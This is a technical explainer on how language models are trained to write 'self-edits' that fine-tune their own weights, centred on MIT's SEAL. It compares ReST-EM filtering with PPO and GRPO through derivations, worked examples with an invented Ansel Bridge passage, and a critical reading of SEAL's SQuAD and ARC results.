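# Filtered behavior cloning and policy gradients for training language models to write self-edits

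## Self-edits and the two ways to train a model to write them

A self-edit is text that a language model writes to change its own weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It contains training data and sometimes settings for the training run, such as the learning rate. Ordinary training software then trains the model on that data. The term comes from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), in which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT describe a system called SEAL.

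Some self-edits teach a model what they should, while others have no effect or make it worse. Researchers therefore train the model to write better ones. They have it write several self-edits for the same material, apply each to a separate copy of the model, test the copies, and use the test scores as rewards. This is a form of reinforcement learning. The model, called the self-edit generator in this role, produces varied outputs, and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely.

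Two kinds of method can use the scores to improve the generator. Filtered behavior cloning keeps the self-edits that scored well, discards the rest and trains the generator to imitate what it kept. Policy gradient methods change the probability of each self-edit in proportion to its reward, usually measured against a baseline, so that a poor self-edit becomes less likely. PPO and GRPO are the most common policy gradient methods in work on language models. SEAL tried both of these, found training unstable and switched to filtered behavior cloning. Other groups have trained similar generators with policy gradients, so the exact difference between the two approaches matters, though it is smaller than their names suggest.

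### From a passage to a reward

Suppose a model has never seen this (invented) passage: "The Ansel Bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry that crossed the river twice a day. The town charged a toll from the first day until 1958, when it finished repaying the loan for the bridge." A researcher puts the passage in the model's prompt and asks for a list of its implications. The model might write:

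- Before 1931, people crossed the river by ferry.
- The town borrowed money to build the Ansel Bridge.
- Drivers paid a toll on the Ansel Bridge for 27 years.
- The Ansel Bridge has had no toll since 1958.

Those four lines are a self-edit. A careful reader could get every fact in them from the passage, but they state the facts in forms closer to the questions someone may later ask, such as how people crossed the river in 1925. A self-edit can also be a list of settings. In a second set of experiments, on grid puzzles, Zweiger and colleagues had the model fill in a short form with which of four methods for generating extra example puzzles to turn on, what learning rate to use, how many passes to make over the data, and whether to train on all the text or only on the answers.

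The next step is the inner loop, which applies one self-edit to a copy of the model and tests the copy. It applies the self-edit by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means adjusting the weights so that a given text becomes more probable. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

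where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt (if there is one), $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the target text and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it.

Changing all the weights for every self-edit would be wasteful, so SEAL uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. Only $B$ and $A$ change during training. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, which SEAL uses for passages, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they have about 262,000 trainable entries, or 1.6% of the original number. Discarding $B$ and $A$ after the test leaves the original model intact for the next self-edit.

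The updated copy answers questions about the bridge without seeing the passage, and the share of correct answers is the post-update reward. Nothing else about the self-edit counts, so a clumsy list that teaches the copy well scores higher than an elegant one that doesn't. A false statement lowers the reward only if it causes a wrong answer.

The outer loop collects the scores and trains the generator on them. In SEAL, the same model writes the self-edits and learns from them. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a teacher model could instead write the self-edits for a student model and be rewarded for the student's progress.

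### The objective and its gradient

Let $C$ be the passage, $\tau$ the test that goes with it, and $e$ a self-edit that the generator writes with probability $p_\theta(e \mid C)$. The outer loop tries to maximise the reward that the generator earns on average over passages and over its own self-edits:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid C)} \big[\, r(e, \tau, \theta) \,\big].$$

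The weights $\theta$ determine which self-edits the generator tends to write, as in any reinforcement learning problem. They also affect the reward, because the inner loop starts from the same weights and what a self-edit can teach depends on what the model already knows. A list of facts about the bridge that once earned a high reward may earn nothing after the model has learned those facts. Zweiger and colleagues conclude that old rewards become outdated, so they work on-policy, using the current model both to sample self-edits and to compute their rewards.

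The second appearance of $\theta$ makes an exact gradient impractical, since the reward comes out of a whole training run followed by graded answers. SEAL treats the reward as a fixed number once the inner loop has returned it, and with that approximation the standard derivation goes through. For one passage, average reward is a sum over all possible self-edits, and since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

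$$\nabla_\theta \sum_e p_\theta(e \mid C)\, r(e) = \sum_e p_\theta(e \mid C)\, r(e)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e \mid C).$$

The right-hand side is again an average over the generator's own self-edits, so a sample of $M$ of them gives an estimate:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e_j \mid C).$$

This is the basic policy gradient. Each self-edit moves the weights in the direction that would make it more probable, scaled by its reward. The log-probability of a self-edit is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same reward multiplies every token's gradient, whether or not that token was useful.

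Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from all the rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible self-edits add up to one whatever the weights are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. But it does change how much the gradient estimate varies from sample to sample. With a sensible baseline, a self-edit with a typical reward contributes almost nothing, instead of a large update that other samples have to cancel. The difference $r_j - b$ is the self-edit's advantage. When it is negative, the update makes that self-edit less probable.

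### PPO and GRPO

Sampling is expensive, so a trainer would like to take several gradient steps on each batch of outputs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that doing this with the basic policy gradient often produces destructively large updates. Their method, PPO, compares the probability of each token under the current weights with its probability under the weights that produced the batch,

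$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(e_t \mid C, e_{<t})}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(e_t \mid C, e_{<t})},$$

and maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, typically 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. Once training has raised its probability to 1.2 times the old value, this expression stops growing and the token gets no further push. For a negative advantage the push stops when the probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value. The minimum keeps the limit one-sided: if updates for other tokens have dragged a good token down to 0.7 times its old probability, the clip does not apply and the gradient pulls it back up.

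Schulman and colleagues measured a large effect from clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best alternative, which penalised large changes in the policy, averaged 0.74. Small networks controlling simulated robots differ greatly from a language model writing training data, but the ranking explains why clipping became the default.

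PPO usually takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that estimates, from the text so far, how much reward the finished output will earn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists two drawbacks of this for language models. The value function is typically about as large as the model itself, and it has to learn an accurate estimate for every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which does without the value function. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and measures each against the others:

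$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of output $i$ receives this same advantage, and the rest of the objective is close to PPO's:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|e_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|e_i|} \Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} \Big\}\right].$$

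Here $|e_i|$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. In its mathematics experiments, *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made a single update after each round of sampling. With only one update per round, all the ratios $\rho$ were exactly 1 when the gradient was computed, so clipping had no effect and the method reduced to the basic policy gradient with group-normalized advantages and a penalty for drift.

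"GRPO" now covers a number of variants, so a report that it worked or failed on some task means little without the settings. *PrAg-PO* (2026) divides once by the total number of tokens in the group instead of averaging within each output, and notes that most training libraries do the same. For self-edits, this changes how much long outputs count. A list of four implications and a list of forty have equal weight under the original formula, but under the newer one the longer list has ten times the weight if its lines are of similar length. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the penalty for drift and raises the upper clipping limit so that improbable tokens can become more likely faster. It also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all outputs in a group earn the same reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves such groups out and trains only on questions for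 which the sample includes both right and wrong answers. If none of a generator's self-edits change the test score, GRPO gets no training signal from them, even though the trainer has already run an inner loop for each one.

### ReST-EM

The filtering methods have their own history. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out reasoning for questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the cycle with the new model. Reinforced Self-Training, or ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023), samples one large batch of outputs and fine-tunes on it several times, with a higher reward threshold each time. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified ReST into ReST-EM, the method that SEAL later borrowed, and applied it to PaLM 2, a Google language model, on competition mathematics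 (MATH) and introductory programming problems (APPS). One round of ReST-EM goes as follows.

1. Sample many outputs from the current model for every problem. The experiments used 32 per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem.
2. Score each output 1 or 0, by checking the final answer or running the program against test cases.
3. Discard the zeros, and keep at most ten of the remaining outputs per problem. Without this cap, easy problems would fill the training set.
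4. Fine-tune on what is left by SFT, starting from the original base model, until reward on a separate validation set stops improving.

The fine-tuned model then does the sampling for the next round. Step 4 always restarts from the base model, so only the data carries over between rounds. ReST instead continues training the latest model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on APPS. Both performed similarly on APPS itself, but restarting from the base model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark that neither version had trained on.

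The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a classical way of fitting a model when part of the picture is hidden. Let $O = 1$ be the event that an output is good, with a probability proportional to its reward $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the problem and $y$ the output. The aim is to make $\log p(O = 1 \mid x)$ as large as possible, which would require a sum over every output the model could write. EM works on a lower bound instead. For any distribution $q$ over outputs,

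$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p(O=1 \mid x, y)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

The E-step holds the model fixed and picks the best $q$, which is $q(y) \propto r(x,y)\, p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)$. For a reward of 0 or 1 this is just the model's own distribution restricted to the outputs that pass, and sampling followed by filtering draws from exactly that distribution. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and picks the best model, which means maximising

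$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\big[\, r(x,y) \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big],$$

and this is SFT on the outputs that passed.

If both steps are exact, no round can lower the bound, but this guarantee covers only the training problems, and real rounds use a finite sample. On MATH, test accuracy for the largest model rose over three rounds to 41.9%. On APPS, which has about a third as many training problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made test results worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting. The paper also tested whether one large sample could replace several rounds. A single round on MATH with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, below the accuracy after the second and third ordinary rounds. Drawing fresh samples from an improved model therefore raised accuracy by a point or two more than drawing extra samples from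 the old one.

### Where the two families coincide

With a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, the basic policy gradient and the gradient of SFT on the kept samples are the same thing up to a constant. Suppose that $K$ of $M$ self-edits earn a 1. The zeros drop out of the sum, and

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e_j \mid C) \;=\; \frac{K}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\,\text{kept}} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e_j \mid C).$$

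The last factor is the direction in which SFT on the $K$ kept self-edits moves the weights. Zelikman and colleagues observed this for STaR, where the 0/1 term in the policy gradient filters the samples, and Zweiger and colleagues use the same argument to justify ReST-EM for self-edits. Both families are therefore reinforcement learning in the same sense.

The identity is exact only for the first gradient step, because after that the model's weights differ from those that generated the self-edits. SEAL's passage experiments fine-tune for two epochs on 50 kept self-edits in batches of ten, which makes ten steps per round. PPO allows for the change in weights by multiplying each token's gradient by the ratio $\rho$, and it stops moving the token's probability further when the ratio leaves the permitted range. SFT does neither, so only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far it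 moves the generator towards the kept self-edits.

The methods also differ more subtly in how they treat rejected self-edits. Filtering ignores them, while a method with a baseline gives them a negative advantage, so the update lowers their probability. A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so with unlimited samples and a single step, both methods would update the model in the same direction. Filtering would also lower the probability of rejected self-edits, because probabilities add up to one and raising the kept self-edits lowers everything else. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction for a given prompt.) In practice, a trainer has five or fifteen self-edits per passage, so it matters whether the update lowers everything else indiscriminately or lowers the particular texts that failed.

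*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes the mechanism for a model that learns to rewrite strings of symbols. Filtering trains the model to copy each successful output whole, including any faulty steps that did no damage. GRPO makes a pattern less likely if it is more common among the failures for a prompt than among the successes, even if some successes contain it. In the bridge example, filtering would add all of a successful self-edit with three useful lines and one false one to the training set, including the false line. GRPO would also reinforce the false line when that self-edit did well, but it would penalize the line when other self-edits containing the same falsehood did badly.

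The logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero but can fall without limit, so a method that uses negative advantages without a clip can keep lowering the probability of samples until the model breaks. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) calls removing negative samples a simple way to avoid such a collapse, and notes that it leaves an objective with an upper bound. The paper adds that training only on positive samples encourages the model to stay near the distribution that produced them, which limits how far it can improve before new samples are needed.

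The families also differ in how often they draw new samples. GRPO, as used in *DeepSeekMath*, samples afresh for every update, while ReST-EM samples once, in bulk, and then trains to completion. Singh and colleagues chose to sample in bulk because continually sampling from very large models takes a lot of compute. For self-edits, though, scoring takes much more compute than sampling, since each score requires an inner loop.

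Finally, filtering reduces the reward to a pass or a fail. The EM derivation does not require this, because any non-negative reward can serve as a weight in the M-step. A trainer could therefore give more weight to a self-edit that taught the model eight answers than to one that taught it six. Filtering lost no information on the problems ReST-EM was developed on, where an answer is either right or wrong, but it does when applied to test scores after a self-edit, which vary by degree.

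### Five self-edits under three rules

Suppose the bridge passage comes with 15 questions, and the model answers 5 correctly before any update. The generator writes five self-edits, and in the inner loop the copies updated on them answer 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 questions correctly. SEAL's paper describes two versions of the filter. One keeps every self-edit that improves on the score before the update, and the other keeps only the best self-edit for each passage. The table compares both with GRPO.

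| Self-edit | Correct answers after the update | Share of training, keeping every improvement | Share of training, keeping the best | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | 7 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | 6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

GRPO's numbers follow from the formula. The mean is 6, the differences from it are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, their squares average 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.41. (Software that divides the sum of squares by four instead of five gets 1.26 and 0.63 in place of 1.41 and 0.71.)

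Keeping every improvement gives A, B and C the same weight, although A added three correct answers and C only one. Keeping only the best separates A from B, but it treats B, which was almost as good as A, the same as E, which lowered the score. GRPO distinguishes all five, but it gives C an advantage of zero even though C raised the score from 5 to 6, because 6 is the group's average. GRPO compares each self-edit with the others in its group, not with the score before the update. If the trainer subtracted that earlier score, 5, instead of the group mean, the advantages would be 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and C would be reinforced. With no baseline and the raw number of correct answers as the reward, even E would be reinforced, half as strongly as A.

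The rules also give different results when every self-edit in a group raises the score or every one lowers it. If the five copies had scored 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, all below the starting point, the filter for improvements would keep nothing. GRPO would return the same five advantages as before and reinforce the least harmful self-edit as strongly as it reinforced A. The filter that keeps the best would also reinforce that self-edit as strongly as A, at least as SEAL ran it, where each of the 50 passages in a round supplied one self-edit for training. If the scores were 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8, the filter for improvements would keep all five self-edits and treat them equally, while GRPO would make the last two less likely even though both had raised the score.

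GRPO also discards the absolute size of a reward. If one copy scores 6 and the other four score 5, the advantages are 2 for the first and −0.5 for each of the others. They would be the same if the first copy had answered all 15 questions correctly. In the 6-to-5 case, both filters would also keep only the first copy's self-edit, because of a single answer that another run of the same fine-tuning might not reproduce.

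## SEAL at MIT: filtering adopted after PPO and GRPO proved unstable

Zweiger and colleagues tried on-policy methods such as GRPO and PPO "but found the training to be unstable", so they adopted ReST-EM, a filtering method they call simpler. Every trained generator in their paper comes from ReST-EM.

### What the authors report about PPO and GRPO

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, gives no training curves, scores or settings for the abandoned PPO and GRPO runs. It doesn't specify whether the MIT team tried the two methods on passages, on puzzles or on both, how many self-edits they compared at a time, or whether the reward was the share of correct answers or only a pass or fail. "Unstable" could mean that the average reward climbed and then collapsed, that it jumped around without ever climbing, or that the generator began to write nonsense. Stopping the run early might have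 made GRPO the better choice if the reward first climbed past the level that filtering reached, but filtering was clearly better under those settings if the reward never climbed.

Later material adds almost nothing to this account. Zweiger and colleagues presented SEAL at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, with an abstract that mentions a reinforcement learning loop but no particular algorithm. An expanded version of the paper still gives instability as the reason for using ReST-EM, according to one reader's notes on it. The team also released its code, but an article on the website Starlog describes the documentation as minimal, with no discussion of convergence criteria or list of common failures during reinforcement learning.

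Zweiger and Pari discussed SEAL in July 2025 on *Deep Papers*, a podcast from Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. Arize's write-up contradicts the paper by quoting Zweiger as saying that the team uses PPO to reinforce the self-edits that worked best. The paper is more reliable on this point because it specifies the ReST-EM procedure down to the batch size and learning rate. The write-up is also imprecise elsewhere. For example, it says GPT-4.1 wrote summaries, but in the paper GPT-4.1 listed implications. Zweiger may have misspoken, or an editor may have misquoted him.

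Some months later, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked Pari by email about extending SEAL to larger models and tasks. He replied that a few reinforcement learning steps had already produced gains, that more compute would hopefully bring more, and that future experiments could explore more advanced methods than ReST-EM, such as GRPO. So he had probably not ruled out GRPO for self-edits.

The time each experiment took probably limited how thoroughly the team could test PPO and GRPO. One round of SEAL's passage training takes about six hours on two Nvidia H100 data-center GPUs. Testing ten settings of GRPO with as many inner loops as SEAL's two rounds would have occupied that hardware for five days, and GRPO often needs many more than two updates. The sentence about instability is therefore good evidence that the team did not get PPO or GRPO working easily, but weak evidence about what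 either method could do with careful tuning.

### Learning the contents of a passage

SEAL's main experiment tests whether a model can absorb a text well enough to answer questions about it without seeing it again. The passages come from SQuAD, a Stanford reading comprehension dataset with over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Readers normally have the passage when they answer, but Zweiger and colleagues withheld it. Their model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, can answer the questions when the passage is in its prompt, but not reliably without it, so SQuAD is a suitable test of what an update adds to the weights.

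For each passage, the model writes a list of implications, a format from earlier work on fine-tuning models on the logical consequences of a text. The software splits the list at line breaks, makes each line a separate training text, and adds the original passage. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for ten epochs (passes over the data) with a batch size of one. The copy answers the questions, and GPT-4.1 marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with SQuAD's reference answer.

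Each round of ReST-EM starts with 50 passages from SQuAD's training set, and the model writes five self-edits for each. Because fine-tuning is partly random, SEAL runs the inner loop three times per self-edit, with different random seeds, and averages the results. A round therefore takes 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 inner loops, at about half a minute each. SEAL then fine-tunes the generator on the self-edit with the highest average for each passage, 50 in total. Two rounds take 1,500 inner loops and produce 100 examples for the generator to imitate.

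The researchers then tested the generator on 200 other passages, which come with 974 questions. In one test, they updated a fresh copy of the model for each passage. In the other, they pooled five self-edits per passage, 1,000 in all, and fine-tuned a single copy on all of them. The table gives the percentage of questions that the updated models answered correctly.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
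|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications from Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications from SEAL after two rounds | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely improved accuracy, while adding implications written by the untrained model raised it by about six points. ReST-EM brought accuracy to 43.7% after one round and 47.0% after two. The SEAL paper reports diminishing returns from further rounds and suggests that the generator had quickly settled on breaking passages into simple facts.

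The gain from ReST-EM, 7.3 points or about 71 more correct answers, is too large to put down to chance in the choice of questions. If each question counts as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is a little over two points. This estimate is rough because both scores come from the same questions, which makes the error smaller, but a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, which makes it larger. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 is 0.7 points, or seven questions, which amounts to a tie. That is still notable for a 7-billion-parameter model against one of OpenAI's large commercial models.

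This calculation leaves out random variation in the outer loop. The paper reports one score per round, without repeated training runs from different seeds, so readers can't tell how much the result would vary with another 50 passages or another sample of self-edits. The same uncertainty affects the comparison with PPO and GRPO, since a method can look stable in one run and fail in the next.

The results for 200 passages together are weaker. SEAL scored 2.8 points above the untrained generator, which is not much more than one standard error. It beat GPT-4.1's data by 4.4 points in the first version of the paper, but SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a secondary summary, gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data, probably from the expanded paper. If these figures are right, a change in the setup raised both scores by more than 14 points and put GPT-4.1 slightly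 ahead. According to the reader's account, the expanded paper also reports that SEAL loses on single passages to Generative Adapter, a system that turns a text directly into a small weight update without fine-tuning. These results count against the claim that self-written training data beats the alternatives, but not against filtering as a way to train the generator, because the fair comparison for that purpose is with the same generator before training.

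The reward covers only questions about the current passage, so it doesn't fall when a self-edit damages the model's performance elsewhere. In a separate test, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages, applied one self-edit after another to the same weights, and retested the earlier passages after each update. Accuracy on those passages gradually fell. They suggest changing the reward to penalize this forgetting. Either filtering or policy gradients could use the changed reward, since both use whatever reward the inner loop returns.

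### The prompt matters as much as the training

All the figures above come from one short prompt for a list of implications. The SEAL paper also tries four other prompts: one for a long list, one for a very long list, one for rewriting the passage in a few different ways, and one for questions and answers. It runs two rounds of ReST-EM with each and tests one passage at a time.

| Prompt | Before training (%) | After round 1 (%) | After round 2 (%) | Total gain (points) |
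|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 7.3 |
| Long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 2.5 |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 7.1 |
| Rewrite | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 | 6.2 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 | 11.4 |

Asking for a "long list" instead of a "list" raised accuracy by 9.6 points, more than the gain from the two rounds of training, which took 1,500 inner loops. The untrained generator with the rewrite prompt also did better than the trained one with the standard prompt. A team with little compute should try several prompts before training.

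Reinforcement learning still improved results with every prompt. Zweiger and colleagues put the gains at roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but their table shows a gain of only 3.1 points after the first round and 2.5 after the second with the prompt for a long list. That is about the size of the standard error, so this prompt alone would not show that training helped. The gains with the other four prompts are large enough to make a general benefit convincing.

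The first round of training raised the score by 5.0 points on average and the second by 1.9. For three of the five prompts, the second round changed the score by less than a point. The three prompts for implications began almost ten points apart and ended at 47.0, 51.8 and 52.1%. Training narrowed the differences between them, but asking for more implications still gave higher scores.

Length may explain part of what the filter selected. Training greatly lengthened the self-edits in the example printed in the paper, which is why the paper also tests longer prompts. Each line of a list is a separate training text, and the inner loop goes over every text ten times with a batch size of one, so a list with twice as many lines gives the copy about twice as many gradient steps. If more steps teach the copy more, a filter that keeps the highest score will tend to keep long lists, whatever the quality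 of each line. But length cannot be the only factor, because a very long list did worse than a long one before training. A test with a fixed number of training steps per self-edit would separate the effect of extra steps from that of line quality, but the paper doesn't report one for passages.

The prompt table also makes the comparison with GPT-4.1 harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 wrote its data from the standard implications prompt, and the paper gives no GPT-4.1 scores for the other prompts. SEAL's 55.6% with the rewrite prompt is far above GPT-4.1's 46.3%, but GPT-4.1 might also have gained from a better prompt. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a 2026 study, later ran the implications and rewrite prompts on a newer model, Qwen3-8B.

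In the table, SEAL's scores differ by more than five points depending on the prompt. A GRPO run that ended five points above or below SEAL's 47.0% would therefore be weak evidence for choosing between filtering and policy gradients, unless both runs used the same prompt and inner loop.

### Choosing training settings for puzzles

In the second experiment, the self-edit is a short list of training settings. The tasks are colored-grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new input. Earlier researchers had found that language models do better at ARC when first fine-tuned on variations of the example pairs, such as rotated or flipped grids. Zweiger and colleagues had their model decide how to do this fine-tuning.

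Self-Adapting Language Models used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with no special training on ARC. Most ARC puzzles are too hard for it, so the experiment used 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles that the model could solve after fine-tuning with good settings. The model filled in the form 15 times for each training puzzle, which gave 165 self-edits. Each one went through its own inner loop and earned a 1 if the updated copy then produced the correct grid, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the generator on the self-edits that earned a 1 and called for no more than 375 training steps. This single round took two to three hours on one GPU.

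The trained generator then wrote five self-edits for each of the 8 test puzzles. Twenty-nine of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before reinforcement learning. The model solved none of the puzzles without fine-tuning on the examples, and all of them with settings that the earlier researchers had chosen by hand.

The improvement on these puzzles is probably real. If the 40 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 72.5% would run from about 57 to 84%, far above the starting rate of 20%. But the five attempts at each puzzle are likely to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, where all five always have the same outcome, the test contains only 8 independent results and the standard error rises from 7 points to 16. Even then, the improvement would be hard to attribute to luck.

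The result is much weaker evidence about anything beyond these puzzles. The SEAL paper used puzzles for which good settings were known to exist, so 72.5% is not an estimate of how often SEAL would solve a random ARC puzzle, and the paper doesn't present it as one. The search space is also small, because the form allows only 32 combinations of yes-or-no choices, plus a learning rate and a number of epochs. A model writing a page of facts can go wrong in far more ways.

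The task does not require the generator to respond to the puzzle. The hand-chosen settings were the same for every puzzle and solved all eight, so a generator that ignored the grids and always wrote down those settings would have beaten SEAL. "Self-Adapting Language Models" accepts this when it justifies its small training set as enough for learning a fixed self-edit. The experiment shows that filtering can find settings that work across several similar puzzles, but it can't show whether filtering teaches a model to choose the right settings for a particular one.

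Pari told VentureBeat that larger models had adapted better in newer experiments, but that the team had not tested whether SEAL's training carries over to entirely new domains or model architectures. He said that much more testing was needed.

### Does ReST-EM optimize SEAL's objective?

The paper also offers a theoretical argument for filtering. Zweiger and colleagues give a self-edit a reward of 1 if it improves the model's performance and 0 otherwise. SFT on the successful self-edits then matches the basic policy gradient, so they conclude that ReST-EM optimizes their objective, provided the reward is treated as fixed with respect to the weights. The argument is sound for one small step, but SEAL's training departs from it in several ways.

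The first departure is the fixed reward. The generator's weights also serve as the starting point of the inner loop, so for one passage the full gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_e p_\theta(e \mid C)\, r(e,\tau,\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_e p_\theta(e \mid C)\, r(e,\tau,\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e \mid C)}_{\text{write better self-edits}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_e p_\theta(e \mid C)\, \nabla_\theta r(e,\tau,\theta)}_{\text{learn more from each self-edit}}.$$

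SEAL estimates the part labeled "write better self-edits" and sets the other to zero. Suppose a small change in the weights would help the model absorb short statements that contain dates. The list about the Ansel Bridge would then earn a higher reward with the same wording. The part that SEAL leaves out would push the weights toward that change.

PPO and GRPO, as normally applied, also leave this term out, so the omission gives neither family an advantage. The term would disappear if a separate teacher model wrote the self-edits for a student, because changing the teacher's weights would then affect the reward only through the self-edits it writes.

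In SEAL, the same model writes the self-edits and learns from them, so an update that improves its writing could also make it a worse learner, and nothing in the update guards against that. The guarantee that comes with expectation-maximization doesn't apply, because it assumes that each output has the same reward before and after the update, and in SEAL the update changes the rewards. Accuracy on new passages did go up, which is empirical evidence that the side effects were tolerable.

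The second departure is the filter. Keeping the best of five, as the passage runs do, amounts to a different reward, because whether a self-edit earns a 1 now depends on the four others that the generator happened to write. Let $F(e)$ be the probability that a new self-edit for the same passage scores lower than $e$. If there are no ties, $e$ beats four others with probability $F(e)^4$, so the average update is proportional to

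$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\big[\, F(e)^4\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e \mid C) \,\big].$$

In effect, the reward is a self-edit's percentile rank among those the generator currently writes, raised to the fourth power. A self-edit at the median wins about 6% of the time, one at the 80th percentile 41% and one at the 95th percentile 81%. The number of questions the updated copy answers affects the reward only through this ranking.

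The paper's objective makes little sense with this reward. One self-edit in five is rewarded however good the generator is, so the average reward is always 0.2 and training cannot raise it. Each round instead moves the generator towards self-edits that would have beaten its earlier ones. This is a sensible way to improve, and the rise in accuracy suggests that it worked, but the paper's derivation does not cover it.

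The SEAL paper doesn't explain why it used the best of five self-edits instead of every self-edit that improved the model. One plausible reason is that a filter for any improvement might have let most of them through, since the untrained generator's implications already raised accuracy from 32.7 to 39.7% on average. If 80% of self-edits improved the model, a generator that imitated those perfectly would move its average self-edit only from the 50th to the 60th percentile of its old range. Perfect imitation of the best of five would move it to the 83rd. Both figures assume that the scores rank the self-edits correctly, but with only about five questions per passage, the ranking is rough. Keeping one winner per passage also gives every passage equal weight in the training set.

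The puzzle runs follow the stated reward more closely. They keep every self-edit that leads to a correct answer, which is an improvement whenever the model could not solve the puzzle beforehand. The 375-step limit changes the objective slightly, because a self-edit that works but needs more steps counts as a failure. The paper describes no cap on successes per puzzle, so an easy puzzle could supply up to 15 training examples while a hard one supplied none. Singh and colleagues had capped solutions per problem in ReST-EM to prevent this imbalance.

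The third departure from the policy gradient comes from taking many steps on one batch, because only the first step matches it exactly. The passage training takes ten steps per round, and the puzzle training goes over its data eight times in minibatches of five. If the generator succeeded about as often on the training puzzles as on the test puzzles, about 33 of the 165 self-edits passed the filter, and the fine-tuning took more than 50 steps.

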